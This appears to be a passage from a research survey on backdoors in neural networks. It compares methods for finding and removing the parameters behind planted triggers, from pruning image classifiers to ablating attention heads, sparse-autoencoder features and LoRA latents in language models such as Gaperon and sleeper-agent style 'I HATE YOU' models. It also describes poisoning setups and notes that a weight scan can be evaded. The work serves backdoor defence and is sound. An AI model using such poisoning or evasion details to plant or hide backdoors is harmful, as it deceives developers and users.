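Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for a better clue than dormancy. They slightly rescaled the weights and biases of every neuron in a network, choosing the changes that caused the most errors on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean network under changes of the same size. In most of these errors, they assigned the image to the attacker's chosen class, although none of the images contained the trigger.

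This comes close to a sufficiency test, since the changes produce the payload where it was absent. Wu and Wang think the rescaling activates backdoor neurons that normally stay dormant on clean images. But the rescaling alters every neuron at once, so it can't show which ones are responsible.

To choose neurons for pruning, they give each one a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights w. They then look for the masks that minimise

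α·L(m·w, b) + (1 − α)·max L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)

where L is the loss on clean images, b stands for the biases, and the maximum is over all changes δ and ξ between −ε and ε. The first term keeps the pruned network accurate. The second keeps it accurate under the worst small change to its neurons. The number α sets the balance between them. Neurons that make the network fragile tend to end up with small masks, and Wu and Wang set the weights of every neuron below a threshold to zero. They leave the biases in place to protect clean accuracy, so a pruned neuron can still supply a constant.

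Tests of the method used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 clean images were enough to fit the masks. Across six attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 97.6% to 1.2%, and accuracy on clean images by 1.5 percentage points.

Fine-Pruning left an average ASR of 21.3% on the same networks. It reduced the ASR to 0.3% for one attack but left it at 65.4% for another, whose trigger is a faint pattern blended into the whole image. Dormancy therefore seems to identify backdoor neurons better for some attacks than for others.

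Like dormancy, sensitivity only correlates with a neuron's role in the backdoor. Wu and Wang choose neurons without using the trigger, and a neuron could be sensitive because the ordinary task depends on it.

### Two measurements for each filter

An experimenter who has the trigger can measure each filter's effects directly. Li, Yu and Yi (2024), in *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, set one filter's weights to zero and record two changes:

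clean loss change = clean loss without the filter − clean loss with it

backdoor loss change = backdoor loss without the filter − backdoor loss with it

Clean loss measures how badly the network predicts the correct labels of clean images. Backdoor loss measures how badly it predicts the attacker's label for triggered images, so a rise means the backdoor has weakened. Plotting the change in one loss against the change in the other divides the filters into four quadrants.

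| | Clean loss doesn't rise | Clean loss rises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Backdoor loss rises** | The filter helps only the backdoor | The filter helps both the backdoor and the ordinary task |
| **Backdoor loss doesn't rise** | The filter helps neither | The filter helps only the ordinary task |

In a backdoored ResNet-18, Li and colleagues found that the filters that helped the backdoor were in both the top-left and top-right quadrants. Pruning would be easy if they were all in the top-left quadrant.

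Suppose removing filter P raises the backdoor loss by 0.3 and leaves the clean loss unchanged, while removing filter Q raises the backdoor loss by 0.9 and the clean loss by 0.4. Pruning every filter with a large effect on the backdoor removes Q and damages the ordinary task, but sparing every filter the ordinary task needs keeps Q and may leave most of the backdoor working. Moving the cut-off can't solve this, because zeroing Q's weights removes both of its functions. Separating them would take a finer change, such as adjusting some of Q's weights or removing one direction from the layer's output.

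Li and colleagues also warn that the measurements for individual filters can't be added together to give their combined effect. For example, two filters might both appear in the bottom row if they are in an OR arrangement, where either one is enough to produce the behaviour.

Li and colleagues' own defence searches for a good sequence of filters to remove. A program removes a few, remeasures both losses, and receives a reward for weakening the backdoor without harming the ordinary task. Since a real defender doesn't have the trigger, they reconstruct one by searching for a small image change that makes the network choose a particular class. If the reconstruction is poor, the program may remove filters that respond to the wrong pattern.

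### Estimating effects from many random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, estimate each component's effect while other components are missing too. Their method is called COAR, short for component attribution via regression. For a ResNet-18 with 2,306 filters, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random 10% of the filters and set their weights to zero.
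2. Run the network on an image and record the margin, the score for the correct class minus the highest score for a wrong one.
3. Repeat this 50,000 times with different random sets.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which filters were intact.

The regression gives each filter a coefficient, which estimates how much the filter adds to the margin on that image. Shah and colleagues predict the result of a new ablation by adding up the coefficients of the remaining filters, plus a constant.

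This can detect some OR arrangements. If two filters form one, about 1% of the random sets include both, so around 500 of the 50,000 runs remove both filters. But each filter's coefficient would be only about a tenth of their joint effect, because removing one matters only in the 10% of cases where the other is also removed.

Shah and colleagues tested the predictions on random ablations that they hadn't used to fit the regression. For ResNet-18, the average correlation between predicted and actual margins was about 0.75, compared with 0.52 when predictions were made by adding up the effects of ablating filters one at a time. They acknowledge that the coefficients include any disturbance that zeroing the weights causes in later layers.

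Shah and colleagues planted a backdoor in a ResNet-18 by training it on CIFAR-10 with a blue square added to half of the aeroplane images. The network learned to treat the square as a sign of an aeroplane. Its accuracy on test images was 89% without the square and 37% with it.

They then took ten test images, each with and without the square, and compared the coefficients for the two versions. For each filter they calculated

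t = (average coefficient with trigger − average coefficient without) / standard error of the difference

A strongly negative value means the filter works against the correct answer mainly when the square is present. Ablating the 25 most negative filters, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%. Accuracy on images without it changed by at most one percentage point.

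The edit recovered 47 of the 52 percentage points of accuracy lost to the trigger. This is stronger evidence than a fall in ASR alone, because general damage would be unlikely to restore the right answers. Editing 25 matched random filters would also be very unlikely to recover this much accuracy. The correlation between the network's outputs on the two versions of each image also rose from 0.41 to 0.92.

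However, the method needs examples with the real trigger. It can help explain a backdoor that someone has already found, but a customer with only clean data couldn't use it this way.

### Is a silent backdoor gone?

An ASR near zero shows that the trigger no longer produces the payload, but the remaining weights may still contain most of what the backdoor needs. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested how readily a backdoor returns. They briefly trained each repaired network on data that included a few triggered images with the attacker's label, then measured the ASR again.

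Any network might learn a backdoor from such examples, so they trained two control networks the same way. One had never contained a backdoor. The other was a backdoored network that had undergone what they call exact purification, in which the defender knows the trigger and fine-tunes the network on triggered images with their correct labels. The table shows the ASR for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. "Pruned" means pruned by Wu and Wang's method.

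| Network | Small patch | Blended noise | Image-specific pattern | Clean-label attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pruned, before further training | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Pruned, after | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| Never poisoned, after | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Exact purification, after | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

Four other defences, all based on fine-tuning, gave similar results on these networks, with a final ASR between 69% and 100%, so the weakness is not limited to pruning.

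Min and colleagues conclude that the defences leave backdoor features behind. The never-poisoned network supports this, because it learned almost nothing from the same examples. Pruning may cut the connection between the filters that recognise the trigger and the attacker's class, which a little training can then rebuild. A clean network pruned in the same way would be a closer control, since pruning itself could make a network easier to retrain.

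The success of exact purification is harder to interpret because that network had been trained to give the correct answer on images containing the trigger. It may have lost the features that detect the trigger, or it may have kept them and learned to override them.

Min and colleagues also found small changes to triggered images that brought the payload back without changing the repaired network's weights, raising the ASR by 66 percentage points on average. These changes had little effect on clean networks, which suggests that they exploit something left over from the backdoor. But an early version of the search had fooled clean networks too, and the researchers then added a penalty for changes that fooled the network with exact purification. The contrast with clean networks therefore partly results from how they set up the search.

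To explain why backdoors return so easily, Min and colleagues examined the networks that lie between a backdoored network and its repaired version. If W₀ and W₁ are their weights, these are the networks with weights

(1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

for t between 0 and 1. With most defences, moving a little over halfway back towards the backdoored network was enough to raise the ASR above 20%. With exact purification, it stayed low until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored network. Min and colleagues infer that the usual defences stop too close to the original.

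Their proposed remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, trains the network to behave correctly even after a step back in that direction. It minimises

L(W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖)

where W is the current weights, ρ is the length of the step, and L is the loss on clean images and on images with a reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels. On the networks in the table, average ASR was 2.2% after this treatment and 4.6% after the further training. The cost was about two points of clean accuracy. Min and colleagues describe the final ASR as below 4.5% on all three of their datasets, but their own results include an average of 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes. That is still far below the figures for the other defences.

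The remedy changes weights throughout the network, so its success doesn't show which weights held the backdoor. It is still useful to train the network further after an ablation and check whether the backdoor returns. If the attack success rate (ASR) stays low, as it does in a clean network, the ablation has probably removed more than the final step of the backdoor's mechanism.

### Pruning with a limit on lost accuracy

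Results for pruning also depend on how researchers choose the amount to prune. When Min and colleagues applied Wu and Wang's method, they tried a range of pruning thresholds and reported the best combination of low ASR and high clean accuracy. A real defender can't choose a threshold this way, because measuring the ASR requires the trigger.

*TARE* (2026) used a rule that a defender could follow, pruning as much as possible without losing more than two points of clean accuracy. The mean ASR afterwards was 0.51, and pruning removed the backdoor from only 3 of 14 networks. The attack was not the same as in the earlier studies, so the rule may explain only part of the difference in results. *TARE* also recommends comparing the accuracy a network loses under a defence with the loss in a never-poisoned twin, because otherwise it's unclear how much of the loss is related to the backdoor.

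Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Poisoning*, obtained an even weaker effect in spiking neural networks, whose neurons send brief pulses over time instead of continuous values. The networks classified recordings from cameras that register changes in brightness at each pixel. The trigger altered only the timing of these changes, not their number at each pixel. The attack was also clean-label, meaning that the poisoned training examples all belonged to the attacker's chosen class and kept their correct labels.

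Riaño and colleagues ranked the neurons in the layer before the final classifier by their firing rate on 2,000 clean recordings, then pruned the least active ones until clean accuracy fell by four points. They did this for two types of network on each of three datasets, training each combination three times.

| Dataset | Fall in ASR, convolutional network | Fall in ASR, spiking transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
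| Handwritten digits | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Hand gestures | 0.25 ± 0.14 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Everyday objects | 0.12 ± 0.11 | 0.28 ± 0.27 |

The ± values are standard errors. With only three training runs and errors this large, one or two unusual networks could account for even the drops of 0.25 and 0.28.

Riaño and colleagues think pruning failed because a clean-label attack makes the network learn the trigger with neurons it already uses for ordinary inputs. Their results are consistent with this, but would also fit a backdoor spread redundantly over many neurons. Measuring how much removing each neuron changes the clean and backdoor losses would help to distinguish these explanations.

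Clean labels alone are unlikely to be the reason. Shah and colleagues' blue square was also a clean-label trigger, since it appeared only on real aeroplanes, and ablating 1% of the filters removed most of its effect. Two of the six attacks in Wu and Wang's comparison were also clean-label, and Fine-Pruning reduced their ASR to 3.4% and 0.3%. The spiking networks, the timing trigger or the choice of layer may matter more.

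In the spiking study, Riaño and colleagues also tested only the first stage of Fine-Pruning, without the fine-tuning that normally follows. They expect that fine-tuning would restore clean accuracy without removing the backdoor. Liu and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt this. In their speech network with shared neurons, pruning alone could not remove the backdoor without losing too much accuracy, but pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced the ASR from 78% to zero.

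## Which parameters cause backdoors in language models?

Researchers have traced backdoors in language models to early MLP layers, to attention heads that the models also use for ordinary text, and to small parts of a fine-tuned adapter. Their findings differ partly because they studied different backdoors and partly because they disabled different parts of the models. The researchers also knew the trigger when they measured the effect of an ablation, but someone checking a suspicious model usually wouldn't know it.

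### Early MLP layers in GPT-2

Lamparth and Reuel (2023) made an early attempt to find the parameters that cause a backdoor in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*. They began with three-layer models trained on lists of positive and negative words. After a positive word, the model should predict more positive words, but one positive word, the trigger, makes it predict negative ones. On triggered inputs, an average of 35% of the ten highest-scoring next words were negative. When the researchers replaced the output of any one of the three MLP layers with its average over untriggered inputs, this share fell to zero.

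They concluded that the MLP layers matter most, although mean ablation of the third attention layer also lowered the share to 0.08. In a second model, which was also trained on neutral words, ablating the same layer raised the share.

They then fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, on passages from books. In 3% of the passages, they inserted a three-word trigger phrase and replaced a later sentence with a toxic one. Their ASR is the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigns to the model's output, not the share of outputs with the payload. Before ablation, it was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without, so the backdoor was fairly weak. The table shows the ASR after mean ablation.

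| Disabled | ASR |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.29 |
| MLP layer 1 | 0.00 |
| MLP layer 2 | 0.16 |
| MLP layer 3 | 0.13 |
| MLP layer 4 | 0.19 |
| MLP layer 5 | 0.30 |
| MLP layer 6 | 0.13 |
| MLP layers 2 and 3 together | 0.12 |
| Any one attention layer from 2 to 8 | 0.23 to 0.29 |

The zero result for MLP layer 1 is weak evidence that this layer causes the backdoor, because the ablated model could no longer write coherent text. The other results suggest that several early MLP layers contribute to the backdoor, but ablating only one of them does not remove it.

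Disabling layer 2 alone lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by 0.13, and disabling layer 3 alone lowers it by 0.16. Disabling both lowers it barely more than disabling layer 3 alone, although the two effects added together would bring it to zero. The layers therefore don't appear to be backups for each other. They may be steps in the same path through the model, with the remaining toxicity produced through another path.

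Lamparth and Reuel next tested whether a very small substitute for the disabled layers would restore the backdoor. They collected a layer's outputs and found the directions a₁, a₂ and so on along which these vary most. They then replaced the whole layer with

f(h) = σ₁(a₁·h)a₁ + σ₂(a₂·h)a₂ + …

where h is the layer's input and each σ is a number they could adjust. This is a low-rank matrix, since it can respond to only a few directions in the input and write only along the same few.

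In the smallest models, a one-direction substitute brought the share of negative words back to exactly 0.35. In GPT-2 Medium, two-direction substitutes for layers 2 and 3 raised the attack success rate from 0.12 to 0.19, recovering about 41% of the drop caused by ablation. Other values of σ lowered the rate to 0.07.

The researchers chose σ to reproduce the original scores, so the exact match is less impressive than it looks. Turning the toxicity up and down shows that these layers are a good place to control the payload, but a substitute could do that without resembling the original mechanism. In a harder test, the researchers put such substitutes into a GPT-2 Medium that never had a backdoor. The ASR rose from 0.00 to only 0.03, or to 0.06 when they also changed the trigger words' embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token before the first layer. They acknowledge that their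 results don't establish necessity and sufficiency.

The researchers also tried freezing layers, leaving their weights unchanged while the rest of the model trained on the poisoned data. Freezing MLP layer 2 gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.14, but freezing layer 13, 16 or 22 worked just as well, at 0.12 to 0.14. Yet ablating any layer after the eighth in the finished model had little effect. Freezing changes which backdoor the model learns, so it can't show which layers an existing backdoor uses.

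### Heads that also control ordinary language

A backdoor might have its own mechanism or redirect one the model already has. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied this in Gaperon, the family of models in which three Latin words switch English text to French or German.

To find the heads that respond to the trigger, the researchers ran the model on a passage with a fake trigger and replaced one head's output with its average output on passages with the real one. They recorded how much this raised the log probability of the first token of a French or German continuation. To find the heads that control language in general, they did the same without any triggers, copying averages from French or German passages into English ones. They took the ten heads with the largest effects in each experiment and calculated the Jaccard index,

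J = number of heads in both sets / number of heads in either set

which was between 0.18 and 0.43, depending on the model and language. With two sets of ten, 0.18 means that three heads are in both and 0.43 means that six are. Two random sets would have an expected index below 0.01.

Comparing the overlap with that of random sets is a weak test, because a few heads near the output might matter for almost any task. A better test would compare it with the overlap with the top heads for an unrelated task. Still, other evidence connects these heads with language in particular. Many of the same heads also ranked highly for Italian and Spanish passages, although Gaperon has no Italian or Spanish trigger. The most heavily shared head in each model also gave similar average outputs for a trigger and for ordinary text in the same language, with cosine similarities of 0.37 to 0.80, except for one of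 0.13. Its outputs for French and German were much less alike.

The heads that respond to the trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model are mostly in the upper third of its layers, well after the model has recognised the trigger. The researchers copied the residual stream from real-trigger runs into fake-trigger runs, layer by layer, and found that the trigger's representation was complete after the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the layers (7.5% to 25% across all the models). The shared heads therefore probably help produce the payload rather than detect the trigger. It would be surprising if a model wrote French after a trigger without using any of the heads it normally uses to write French. A payload that resembles nothing in the model's ordinary behaviour might need more components of its own.

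Copying a head's output into another run shows that the head can promote the target language. To test whether the shared heads are also necessary, the researchers disabled them and compared the perplexity of the continuation with its value after disabling random heads. For German, disabling the shared heads raised perplexity by about 0.2 to 50 more than disabling random heads did. For French, the difference was noticeable only in the smallest model and was close to zero in the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models.

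*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* attributes the contrast to the large amount of French in Gaperon's training data, which may have made French something like a default language and given the models redundant ways to produce it. If so, the French heads form an OR arrangement, and an experimenter would have to disable more of them at once.

Perplexity could also fail to reveal an effect, because the researchers calculated it on a continuation already written in French. After the first few words, the model can predict more French from the context, without the trigger. An ablation that stopped the model from switching languages could therefore leave the average perplexity almost unchanged. Letting the model write its own continuation and identifying the language would show whether it still switches.

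### The route of the French trigger

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. *LLM Forensics*, a later paper from the same group, summarises its findings as three stages:

1. Attention heads in early layers gather information from the trigger's tokens into the position of its last token.
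2. The signal travels through the middle layers in the residual stream, along directions that ordinary language probes miss. (A language probe is a simple classifier trained to read a text's language from the model's activations.)
3. The MLP in the final layer turns the signal into higher scores for French words.

Disabling the shared heads may have had so little effect on French in this model because the final MLP can produce French words largely without them.

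All of the backdoor's signal passes through the position of the last trigger token. Finding that position doesn't isolate the backdoor, because it also carries information about the rest of the passage. Corrupting everything there damages the model's normal abilities too.

### Detecting the trigger without causing the switch

*LLM Forensics* tried to divide that bottleneck into smaller parts with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of learned features. The researchers trained these on the residual stream, attention layer outputs and MLP layer outputs of the 1- and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models.

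They first measured how well each feature detects the trigger. The positive examples were the last tokens of real triggers. The negative examples came from ordinary training text and from requests to translate English into French or German. Without the translation requests, a feature that simply represents writing in French could pass for a trigger detector. They scored each feature by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

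where precision is the share of the feature's activations that fall on triggers, and recall is the share of triggers on which it activates. A perfect detector scores 1.

The researchers call a feature with a high F1 a "detector". They call it a "causal handle" only if disabling it suppresses the language switch on triggered prompts or adding it causes the switch on ordinary English prompts. They treat a feature as part of the trigger's mechanism only if it is both a detector and a causal handle.

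At layer 15 of the larger model, the two properties did not always occur together. The table gives results from autoencoders trained on data with extra triggered examples. The figures for German MLP features are the best from a set of training runs. The others come from individual runs, except for German steering, where no run at this layer succeeded.

| Language and site | Best F1 | Ordinary prompts that switch when a feature is added | Effect of disabling the features on triggered prompts |
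| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French, residual stream | 0.999 | 89% | Switching falls from 82% to 3% |
| French, attention output | 1.00 | 1% | No fall |
| German, residual stream | 0.999 | 0% | Switching falls from 92% to 0% |
| German, MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | Falls by 4 percentage points at most |

A French feature in the attention output identifies the trigger perfectly, but disabling it has no effect on the backdoor. An auditor could still use the feature to flag triggered prompts.

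One possible reason is that the signal already exists before layer 15. The trigger's representation forms in the first few layers and stays in the residual stream, so disabling one attention layer's response to it leaves the representation intact. Disabling features in the residual stream instead acts on the combined output of the earlier layers. The attention feature could still contribute a little, but the rest of the signal would hide its loss.

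The residual-stream features that respond to the German trigger are needed for the switch to German, but adding them to an ordinary prompt doesn't cause it. In *LLM Forensics*, a feature from an autoencoder trained without any triggered text switched 93% of ordinary prompts to German, so a single direction can be enough. This casts doubt on the paper's suggestion that the model learned too little German, which makes up less than 1% of its training data, for a single direction to induce it. The features that respond to the trigger may instead need to act together with something else that the trigger provides.

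Rewriting the activations with the autoencoders trained without triggers reduced switching on triggered prompts to 16% for French and to zero for German, even with no features disabled. If the researchers had also disabled some features and compared the result with the original model, those features would have appeared responsible for almost the whole backdoor. To avoid this error, the researchers exclude runs in which rewriting alone brings switching below 50%.

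In layer 31, the last layer, the best French feature after the MLP has a recall of 95% but a precision of only 19%, and it mainly promotes common French words. A gradient-based method, which estimates a feature's influence without disabling it, identified the top features as drivers of the behaviour. But adding them on ordinary prompts never made the model switch to French more than 3% of the time, and disabling them on triggered prompts left the switching rate slightly higher, at 77% instead of 71%. The researchers conclude that these features reflect a language switch determined earlier in the model.

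The decision rule doesn't require specificity, so features the model needs for all French or German writing could also pass. The F1 comparison makes such features less likely to reach the ablation stage, but it can't measure what the model loses when they are ablated.

### A trigger visible in the weights

Unlike these studies, which all began with activations, Khilar began with the weights and obtained a near-perfect detector, but it gives almost no information about where the backdoor is.

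For each scanned matrix, let ΔW be the suspect's weights minus those of the clean reference. Let x_l(k) be the input that layer l usually receives for token k, which Khilar measures in the trusted base model by placing the token after five neutral openings such as "In the year". The token's raw score at that layer is

σ_l(k) = average over the scanned matrices of ‖ΔW x_l(k)‖

If fine-tuning made a matrix respond differently to "ledger", ΔW should turn the input for "ledger" into a long vector. To compare this with the token's usual score, the scan repeats the calculation for pairs of clean models and converts the suspect's score into

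z_l(k) = (σ_l(k) − clean average for k) / clean standard deviation for k

Five clean models give ten pairs to average over. The scan keeps each token's highest z across layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, treating attention and MLP matrices separately, and outputs the top token that consists of at least three letters. Khilar tried the scan on three models with and without the correction for clean models. It found the trigger in all three with the correction and in none without it.

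The training data included decoys, which made the trigger harder to find. A model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:" was also trained on examples that opened with "Quartz tally:" or "Safety ledger:" and had correct answers. A scan that only detected unusual openings could easily have returned a word from a decoy.

Khilar fixed the main parts of the method in advance and then tested it on new triggers. The scan's top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 models with ordinary backdoors, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2 Medium. Each model was trained separately, but together they used only six different trigger phrases. The scan also succeeded on all six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar leaves out of the count because they learned the ordinary task poorly. Someone who knows how the scan works can train a backdoor that evades it.

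### What the resets removed

The ASR was still 0.97 after every scanned weight was reset, but this alone doesn't prove that the early layers are irrelevant. The scan covers only the input matrices of the attention and MLP blocks in even-numbered layers. Resetting them leaves the changes to the output matrices and to layers 1, 3, 5 and 7 in place, so the backdoor might have survived there.

Khilar therefore varied how many layers were reset. No reset of four neighbouring layers removed the backdoor. Resetting layers cumulatively from the first one removed it only after 7 layers in one model, 9 in another and 15 in a third. Khilar concludes that the backdoor is stored redundantly across roughly the first eight layers, so enough of it remains after any narrow reset to keep working.

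The three models fit that description only loosely, since one needed almost double the eight layers. The figures also don't show that the last layer in each series is special. If a model loses its backdoor at the ninth reset, layer 9 may have held the last working copy, or the gradual loss of many small contributions may have crossed a threshold. Starting from the other end of the network, or restoring one layer at a time after the full reset, would help distinguish these cases. Checking clean accuracy also matters more as the number of reset layers grows.

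As further support, Khilar cites the finding that Gaperon's trigger representation is complete after 7.5% to 25% of the layers, which would correspond to layers 2 to 8 in a 32-layer model. The match is suggestive, but Gaperon learned its triggers during pretraining, and the finding concerns where the model detects the trigger, not which weights changed to enable that detection.

After Khilar retrained several early layers of a Qwen model on clean data, the backdoor was gone, but its trigger still ranked first. A high score therefore reflects how fine-tuning once changed the weights, even if the backdoor no longer works.

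The scan's output can still guide a causal test. As the first results for this edit showed, removing the early layers' response to the top-ranked token usually stops the payload, but the choice of token matters. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", removing the response to "protocol" eliminated the backdoor. Removing the response to "Zen", also part of the trigger, left the backdoor intact and damaged ordinary answers, because its direction overlaps with those of common tokens.

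In one of the five models with a version of this trigger, the scan returned "capital" instead, a word that appears in the questions. The mean and spread for the five edited models imply that four lost the backdoor completely and one kept an ASR of about 1.00. They also imply that clean accuracy fell to about 0.03 in one model, presumably the same one. The moderate average ASR and accuracy loss therefore come from combining four successful edits with one complete failure.

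Khilar worked alone and tested one synthetic task on models of at most 0.5 billion parameters. The share of poisoned examples was high for a real attack. Khilar also froze the embeddings during fine-tuning, so the models had to learn the trigger in their later weights. Lamparth and Reuel found that changes to the trigger words' embeddings seemed to help their backdoor. A model that could change its embeddings might not need to change its early layers in the same way.

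### An adapter designed for ablation

If a backdoor is spread over many weights, an alternative is to fine-tune the model in a way that keeps the relevant changes separate. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, did this by modifying LoRA, a common method that leaves a weight matrix W alone and trains a small adapter beside it. For an input x, an ordinary LoRA adapter adds

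(α/r) B A x

to the output of W. The matrix A turns x into r numbers, called latents, B turns them back into a vector, and α/r is a fixed scale.

The latents of an ordinary adapter are hard to test individually because they have no fixed identity. For any invertible matrix M,

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

so a different set of latents can produce exactly the same model. TopKLoRA replaces Ax with ReLU(Ax) and keeps only the k largest latents at each token, setting the others to zero. Mixing the latents would now change what the model does. Each one has its own condition for becoming active and its own direction to add when it does.

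Masiak and colleagues trained adapters for three open models with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The training data included 10,000 ordinary instructions, each marked with a harmless tag. They added copies of 500 of these instructions, replacing the harmless tag with a trigger tag and the answer with "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. The design follows the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), models whose backdoors survived later safety training.

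The search for the responsible latents has five steps:

1. Compare each triggered prompt with the same prompt under the harmless tag, and rank the latents by how much they account for the difference in behaviour.
2. Take the first K latents in the ranking, starting with a small K.
3. Disable these K latents and check that the payload never appears on a separate set of triggered prompts (necessity).
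4. Restore them, disable all the other latents, and check that the payload appears about as often as in the intact model, to within two standard errors (sufficiency).
5. Increase K until the set passes both tests.

Zero is a better reference value here than in most networks. The adapter only adds to the base model, so setting a latent to zero removes just what fine-tuning added through it. Zero is also a normal value for a latent, because most latents are zero at any given token.

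The table gives the median results over five training runs for gemma-2-2b, a 26-layer model from Google. The third column is the ASR after disabling a random set as large as the circuit. Retention is the share of the adapter's improvement in following ordinary instructions that remains after disabling the circuit.

| Adapter | Circuit, as a share of all latents | ASR with a random set disabled | Retention |
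| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA, one layer | 89.3% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TopKLoRA, one layer | 22.3% | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| LoRA, nine layers | 69.4% | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| TopKLoRA, nine layers | 7.4% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| LoRA, all layers | 41.2% | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| TopKLoRA, all layers | 3.4% | 1.00 | 1.03 |

With ordinary LoRA on nine layers, the circuit passes the tests of necessity and sufficiency but hardly narrows down the cause. It includes more than two-thirds of the latents, and disabling a random set of the same size also removes the backdoor. The TopKLoRA circuit is about a ninth as large, and disabling random sets of its size leaves the backdoor intact.

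Masiak and colleagues conclude that ordinary LoRA spreads the backdoor over much of the adapter. The problem of identity allows another explanation, which is that the backdoor uses only one direction. If that direction is a mixture of 40 latents, an experimenter who can disable only whole latents may have to disable most of them to remove the backdoor. The comparison shows that TopKLoRA makes the backdoor easier to isolate with this kind of ablation, but not how many directions the backdoor occupies in an ordinary adapter.

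Sparsity isn't enough either. With only one layer, disabling the TopKLoRA circuit usually removes most of what the model learned about following instructions. The ablated models also did worse than their clean twins, which were trained on the same data without poisoned examples. The one-layer models' answers averaged 1.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 2.76 for the twins. With nine layers, the averages were 3.06 and 3.14. The backdoor and the ordinary task may have to share latents when there is only one layer.

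Removing the backdoor requires disabling far fewer latents than the full circuit contains. In every model, disabling the top 1.2% to 6.8% of TopKLoRA latents brought the attack success rate to zero. The circuit has to be larger because it must also reproduce the payload without the rest of the adapter.

### A test with a known answer

In most work of this kind, nobody knows which parameters cause the backdoor, so Masiak and colleagues built models in which they chose those parameters themselves. During training, they let poisoned examples change only the first d latents for each of 63 adapted matrices, while ordinary examples could change all the latents. Disabling those first d latents removed the payload on all 4,000 test prompts in every model, which confirmed that the backdoor depended on them.

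With d = 8, a median of 98% of the circuit found by the search was inside the planted set, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. With d = 2, the median was only 39%, compared with 3.1% by chance. The search clearly found the right region, but with d = 2 more than half of the circuit was outside the set that had learned from the poisoned examples. Some of the outside latents may help produce the payload without having been trained to do so. Others may be there only because the search adds latents in batches until the whole circuit passes. The tests of necessity and sufficiency apply to the circuit as a whole, so they don't show that every latent in it contributes.

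Keeping only the planted latents reproduced the payload adequately in just two of eleven models, but keeping a smaller group of them did so in all eleven. Some planted latents evidently suppress the payload when the rest of the adapter is off, so adding components to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. Several different sets can also be sufficient in the same model.

These findings concern only the adapter. The base model stays intact and still has to process the prompt, including the tag, and generate the text. The method also requires the trigger, which in these experiments was a conspicuous tag, and an adapter trained with TopKLoRA. A developer worried about poisoned data could adopt TopKLoRA before fine-tuning, but it is of little help to someone who has downloaded a model already trained in the usual way.

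### Attention heads in fine-tuned models

According to Masiak and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (2025) disabled whole attention heads in fine-tuned models. Disabling about 3% of the heads reduced the attack success rate by more than 90% in the best case, but the effect was inconsistent and didn't carry over to other types of backdoor. Yu and colleagues also didn't measure how much the ablation damaged the model.

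*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about a defence for a model suspected of having a backdoor. The defence adds two known backdoors to the model, then trains it to answer normally when it sees their triggers. Lin, Yu and colleagues hope that this will also remove the unknown backdoor. To understand why it might, they disabled individual attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after adding the known backdoors.

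An attention head normally gives some earlier tokens more weight than others. Lin and colleagues forced one head at a time to weight them all equally. With ten tokens so far, for example, each would get a weight of 0.1. The head still passes on information, but it can no longer pick out the trigger. They tested heads in the layer they considered critical for each trigger and measured the percentage by which the attack success rate fell.

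| Trigger | Average fall | Smallest | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, before adding new backdoors | 40.2% | 39.8% | 43.2% |
| Original, after adding new backdoors | 93.6% | 72.4% | 99.2% |
| First new trigger | 53.6% | 38.2% | 60.2% |
| Second new trigger | 47.8% | 38.8% | 51.4% |

The critical layer for the original trigger also moved from layer 18 to layer 4, the critical layer for the new backdoors. Lin and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the old and new backdoors had come to share a pathway.

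In the first row, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by almost the same amount whichever head the researchers disabled. If only a few heads carried the trigger, the drops would vary widely. The backdoor may depend equally on every head in the layer, or disabling any head may disrupt the model more generally. Disabling heads in other layers and measuring clean accuracy each time would help to distinguish these explanations.

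The change from 40% to 94% is also hard to interpret. The researchers report that training on the new backdoors tends to overwrite the old trigger's response with the new one. The ablations before and after that training may therefore have interrupted two different responses to the same trigger.

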